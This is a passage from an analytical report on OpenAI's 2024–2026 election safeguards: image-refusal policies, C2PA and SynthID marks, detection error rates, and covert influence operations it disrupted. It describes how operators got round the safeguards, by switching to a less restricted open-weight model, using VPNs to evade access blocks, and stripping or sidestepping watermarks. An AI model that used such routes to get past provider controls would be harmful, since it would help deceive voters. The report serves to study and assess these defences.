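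Those mistakes concern who is on the ballot, but OpenAI said Democracy Works would supply only voting logistics, so they show a gap in the safeguard's coverage more than a failure of the data. Schaul and Duncan also noticed that ChatGPT put a link to a trusted partner's site below many election answers. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, called the link a step in the right direction but doubted that disclaimers do much, since people tend to believe what a chatbot tells them.

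### Refusing pictures of politicians

OpenAI estimated that in the month before the 2024 election, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. This count doesn't show how many requests succeeded, because OpenAI did not publish the refusal rate. If ChatGPT refused 95 per cent of such requests, about 13,000 succeeded. At a refusal rate of 99 per cent, about 2,500 did, and at 50 per cent, about 250,000.

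The count is also a poor measure of how much deception OpenAI prevented. Somebody who rephrased a refused request five times may have added five to the total, and many of the requests were presumably jokes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had come closer to measuring a rate in March 2024. It tested four image generators, including the one in ChatGPT Plus, and got misleading election images in 41 per cent of its attempts overall. ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for a picture of a candidate. The set of prompts was limited, but this result makes the 50 per cent scenario unlikely, at least for requests that name a candidate plainly. The generators as a group did worst on scenes of supposed fraud, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. A rule about real people does not cover such scenes, because they can be convincing without showing a politician.

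OpenAI dropped the general refusal in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. It began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out, and relied on narrower rules against harmful uses. The change allowed satire and other legitimate uses that the old filter had blocked. Of the safeguards in the January 2024 post, OpenAI most clearly reversed this one.

The company addressed the other weakness in October 2026. When a user requests an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-style illustration instead of a realistic one. OpenAI reasoned that people are less likely to mistake a drawing for documentary evidence. The measure is well suited to requests for images of ballots in a bin, provided ChatGPT recognises them. A user who asks instead for a bin full of paper envelopes behind a school may still get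 a realistic image.

### Marks of origin

For images that do get made, OpenAI relied on disclosing their origin. The signed C2PA record includes a hash, a string of characters computed from the image. A checking program recomputes the hash to detect changes to the image and verifies the signature to detect changes to the record.

The C2PA record is stored in the image file separately from the pixels, so it is easily lost. A screenshot copies only the pixels into a new file, and many social media sites strip such data from uploads. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether an image came from OpenAI, though a valid one is good evidence that it did.

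The detection tool was meant to help in those cases. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it recognised about 98 per cent of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of images not made by AI. It flagged between 5 and 10 per cent of images from other companies' generators. Even if these internal results are accurate, many of the images the tool flags could be false alarms when few of those checked come from DALL·E 3. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which 100 come from DALL·E 3 and the rest are ordinary photographs. The tool would catch about 98 of the 100 and could wrongly flag nearly 50 photographs, so up to about a third of the images it flagged would be ordinary photographs.

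In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID, Google's watermark, to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. SynthID changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it keeps the watermark. The C2PA record can hold more information, so OpenAI uses both. OpenAI also opened a preview of a public website where anyone can check an image for either mark, whereas in 2024 only selected testers could use its detection tool.

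People can still remove the marks deliberately, a limitation acknowledged in the checking tool's own FAQ (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). The site also looks only for marks from OpenAI's products, so a fake made with an open-weight model would produce no match, the same result as a genuine photograph.

Even a mark that nobody could remove would address only part of the problem. For the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 collected by the magazine Wired, and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Viewers could have learned from a label how those were made, but there was no deception to expose. For the deceptive half, they argued that people could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. An old photograph with a false caption,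 for example, would carry no AI watermark.

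## Covert influence operations

OpenAI also promised in January 2024 to work against large-scale influence operations. That May it began publishing reports on the operations it had stopped, and it was still doing so in late 2026. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Researchers at Clemson University made their own counts for two networks active in 2024, and these provide a partial check on OpenAI's reports.

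### How OpenAI finds and stops an operation

OpenAI's investigations start with leads from its own monitoring or from outsiders. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035, and OpenAI's investigators used Microsoft's report to find related ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), they matched text generated by those accounts to articles on five websites and to short comments posted by more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had already acted against, which nobody had publicly connected with the websites before.

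OpenAI can see an operator generating text but does not always know where the text ends up, as it acknowledged in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). A social media company, by contrast, can see a suspicious post but usually can't tell which tool produced it. Matching generated text to a post is even harder when the operator rewrites ChatGPT's draft before posting it.

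Banned operators can return by opening new accounts, and Russian operators have used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on access from Russia.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the six-step Breakout Scale, published by the American think tank Brookings, to rate most of the influence operations it reports. Ben Nimmo devised the scale before joining OpenAI, where he co-wrote the October 2024 report. The rating depends on how many platforms an operation uses, whether its material gets into the mainstream media, and whether it spreads beyond the community where it started.

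Category One is activity on a single platform that no real audience picks up. Category Two covers operations that either reach some real people on one platform or post on several platforms and reach almost nobody. Category Three operations use several platforms, and some real people engage with them. OpenAI gave that rating to Stop News, a Russian operation whose fake British news sites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with local organisations. Some of these, including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire, published details of the partnerships on their own websites. An operation reaches Category Four if mainstream media amplify it, and can reach Category Five if a public figure responds to it. Category Six is for operations that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

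The scale measures how far an operation spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. A government's denial of a false story is a sign that the story spread, but the denial may also have persuaded most people that it was false. An operation that won over a few hundred voters in a close local race could still get a low rating. Persuasion experiments such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues measure changes of opinion but not reach.

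Nor does the rating reflect how much AI contributed. An operation can reach Category Five with ChatGPT doing little more than its paperwork.

### The 2024 record

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate text, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix code. OpenAI rated none of the five above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations in six categories. Some operators carelessly published the models' refusal messages on their own websites and social media accounts.

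By October OpenAI was reporting "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks" since the start of the year. That total included hackers, a gambling spam network and other deceptive activity as well as influence operations. Only four of the networks had posted about elections, and OpenAI put all four in Category Two.

| Network | Origin | Election content | Source of OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
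| Zero Zeno | STOIC, Israel | Comments on India's election, stopped within 24 hours | Not given in the October report |
| A2Z | United States | Comments on the European Parliament election in France and on politics in four other countries | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Rwandan network | Rwanda | Posts praising the ruling party | Clemson University |
| STORM-2035 | Iran | Articles and comments on the US presidential election | Microsoft |

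Only the Rwandan network dealt exclusively with an election. STORM-2035 also wrote about Gaza, Venezuela and Scottish independence. Some of its websites posed as progressive and others as conservative, and its X accounts included supposed supporters of both main US presidential candidates. Most of its posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of people sharing its articles on social media.

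A2Z was the most technically ambitious of the four. Its operators used OpenAI's API to manage fake personas, analyse other people's posts and draft replies in many languages. OpenAI identified around 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook. Real people sometimes replied to them, occasionally to disagree, but the most-followed account OpenAI found on X had 222 followers.

The October report included eight case studies of influence operations and other deception. OpenAI found four of them, including A2Z, through its own investigations. Outsiders supplied the leads for the other four: Clemson for Rwanda, Microsoft for STORM-2035, Meta for Stop News, and public reporting for a hoax about a supposed Russian troll. This is a better record than OpenAI's handling of campaign chatbots, where journalists prompted it to act in the known cases. But the leads from outsiders included those for the only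 network devoted to an election and the one that wrote most about the American vote.

After the US election, OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" of operations related to that election "attracting viral engagement or building sustained audiences through the use of our models". OpenAI was describing only what it had seen. It allowed that operations with small audiences had existed, and it left out any that used another company's models. The statement could be accurate even if many networks had tried to influence American voters.

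### Two counts of the Rwandan network

Rwanda voted on 15 July 2024, with President Paul Kagame certain to win. On 20 June, Clemson's Media Forensics Hub published *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a report on a network of X accounts that supported Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. The researchers had noticed the accounts flooding discussions of Rwanda Classified, an investigation by journalists that was critical of the government. They identified at least 464 accounts, which had posted more than 650,000 messages since January, according to an allAfrica article by a researcher working with the Hub.

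OpenAI followed up on Clemson's lead and in early July banned ChatGPT accounts that were generating posts for the ruling party. Some of the accounts on X posted hundreds of times an hour, and many posted the same text. The operators then created new ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI also found and banned. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes the output as "at least in the thousands of tweets".

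The figures differ so much because they count different things. Clemson counted everything that the 464 accounts in its study had posted in about half a year, on any subject. OpenAI started from the ChatGPT accounts and counted the election posts it could match to their output. According to Africa Confidential, just over half of the messages in Clemson's count supported Rwanda's position on the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which leaves some 300,000 on other subjects. Those could include earlier posts, posts that people or other AI tools wrote, and ChatGPT text that OpenAI never matched, but the public figures don't show how many of each.

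OpenAI's finding of low engagement therefore applies only to the posts it identified, which received single-digit numbers of replies, likes and shares at most. But the operators may not have needed likes. They repeated a few hashtags, apparently to get them onto X's list of trending topics, where people who followed none of the accounts would see them. Some of the hashtags reached the national top ten. The ruling party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, had used one of them repeatedly, so OpenAI could not determine how much the AI-written posts had contributed.

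OpenAI acted reasonably quickly, less than two weeks after Clemson published, but the network had by then been active since January and the vote was days away. The bans did not end the operation. Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* later described an account from Clemson's list that was attacking South Africa's president, with pictures made by Grok. Because Grok is built into X, the network's operators could replace the tool OpenAI had taken away with one from the platform they were posting on.

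### Networks missing from OpenAI's count

On 30 September 2024, Clemson's researchers published a report on a second network, which targeted American voters. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 X accounts that had made over 130,000 posts since early that year. The accounts posed as conservatives and supported Donald Trump. They also attacked Democrats in four Senate races and took sides in two Republican primaries. They posted replies about sport too, apparently as camouflage. The researchers thought the campaign was possibly, "if not likely", domestic.

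Engagement was very low. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. But the accounts only replied to real people, so people reading those conversations saw the posts, and a typical post got several dozen views. An average of 30 would make nearly four million views in total, including some repeat views by the same people.

The network seems to have first used OpenAI's technology. In a reply to Senator Sherrod Brown on 7 May 2024, one of its accounts accidentally identified itself as an AI model trained by OpenAI. This single reply is suggestive but not conclusive, because models trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes describe themselves the same way. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model adapted to refuse fewer requests. The evidence for Dolphin is much stronger, because the posts frequently identified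 the model by name.

Linvill and Warren did not establish why the operators switched. OpenAI's models may have refused their requests, OpenAI may have closed their accounts, or they may have wanted a cheaper alternative. The network's output rose markedly from mid-June, shortly before the Biden–Trump debate. Its busiest months came after the switch, when OpenAI could no longer see or refuse its requests.

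OpenAI does not appear to have reported this network. It is not among the four election networks OpenAI listed in October 2024, nine days after Clemson's report came out, and no case title in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) matches it. OpenAI presented the October case studies as a sample, but it gave the four election networks as a total for the year so far. If the network used OpenAI's models until June 2024, that total should have been at least five. OpenAI may have closed some of the accounts without realising they belonged together.

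The count also ended two months before Ghana's December 2024 election. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found another network concerned with that election, so the four cases are a minimum for the year.

OpenAI banned the operators of the A2Z network in early June, and the social media accounts it had identified went silent throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. The operators had relied on AI for so many steps that losing access disrupted all of those steps at once. Some of the accounts began posting again in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-written, but OpenAI found that the text had not come from its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) linked the people behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had disrupted earlier that year.

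The ban on A2Z was still worthwhile, since the operation then went silent for more than two months, a period that included three elections. The ban delayed the operators but could not stop them permanently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes the use of several AI models at different stages of one operation, so a single company may see only part of the work.

### Operations that reached further

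OpenAI's later reports include operations with much wider reach than the election networks of 2024. Most did not concern elections, so the comparison is more useful for understanding how operations spread than for understanding voting. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* reported an operation that had placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media.

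In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's website listed famous scholars among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written social media posts promoting the site, but not the articles or country reports. The posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) rates the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

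On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America it called "Dark Clark". It was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

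The widest-reaching case began in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events on Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

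The operators had reason to exaggerate their claims, because they were reporting to their superiors. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for some events they did not cause, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They had used ChatGPT mostly to write these internal reports, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work.

In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation whose operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. One fake journalist posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone, so not every placement meant that an editor had been fooled. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of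 social media comments, which attracted little attention.

This contrast within one operation suggests that access to an established audience mattered more than being able to generate text. AI may still have helped the operators gain that access. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told NPR that AI made the articles' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve a few years earlier.

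### Why the 2024 operations reached so few people

OpenAI's safeguards probably account for only part of the low reach in 2024. The company stopped Zero Zeno's comments on India within a day and silenced A2Z during several elections, which gave both less time to find an audience. Its models also refused some of the operators' requests. But most of the posts OpenAI measured had drawn almost no engagement before any ban.

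The operators of Clemson's American network spent their busiest months using a model with few restrictions, but they still got hardly any likes or reposts. Even without OpenAI's safeguards, they had the same problem as the operators OpenAI had banned, which was that their accounts had few genuine followers. Nimmo had argued in May 2024 that operators would struggle without a credible way to reach people, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, likewise describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produced poor content and got minimal visible engagement.

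Weak distribution is therefore the better explanation for the networks that OpenAI and Clemson found, but it cannot account for any they missed. Somebody would probably have noticed a huge network of fake accounts attracting millions of likes, even if OpenAI had not. A false story that real news outlets pick up is harder to trace. The press had already carried some of the Dark Clark stories before OpenAI tied them to Russia, which it could do largely because the operators had used ChatGPT to write up their work. A similar operation in 2024 whose operators wrote their own reports, or used an open-weight model, could have reached a large audience without appearing in OpenAI's figures.
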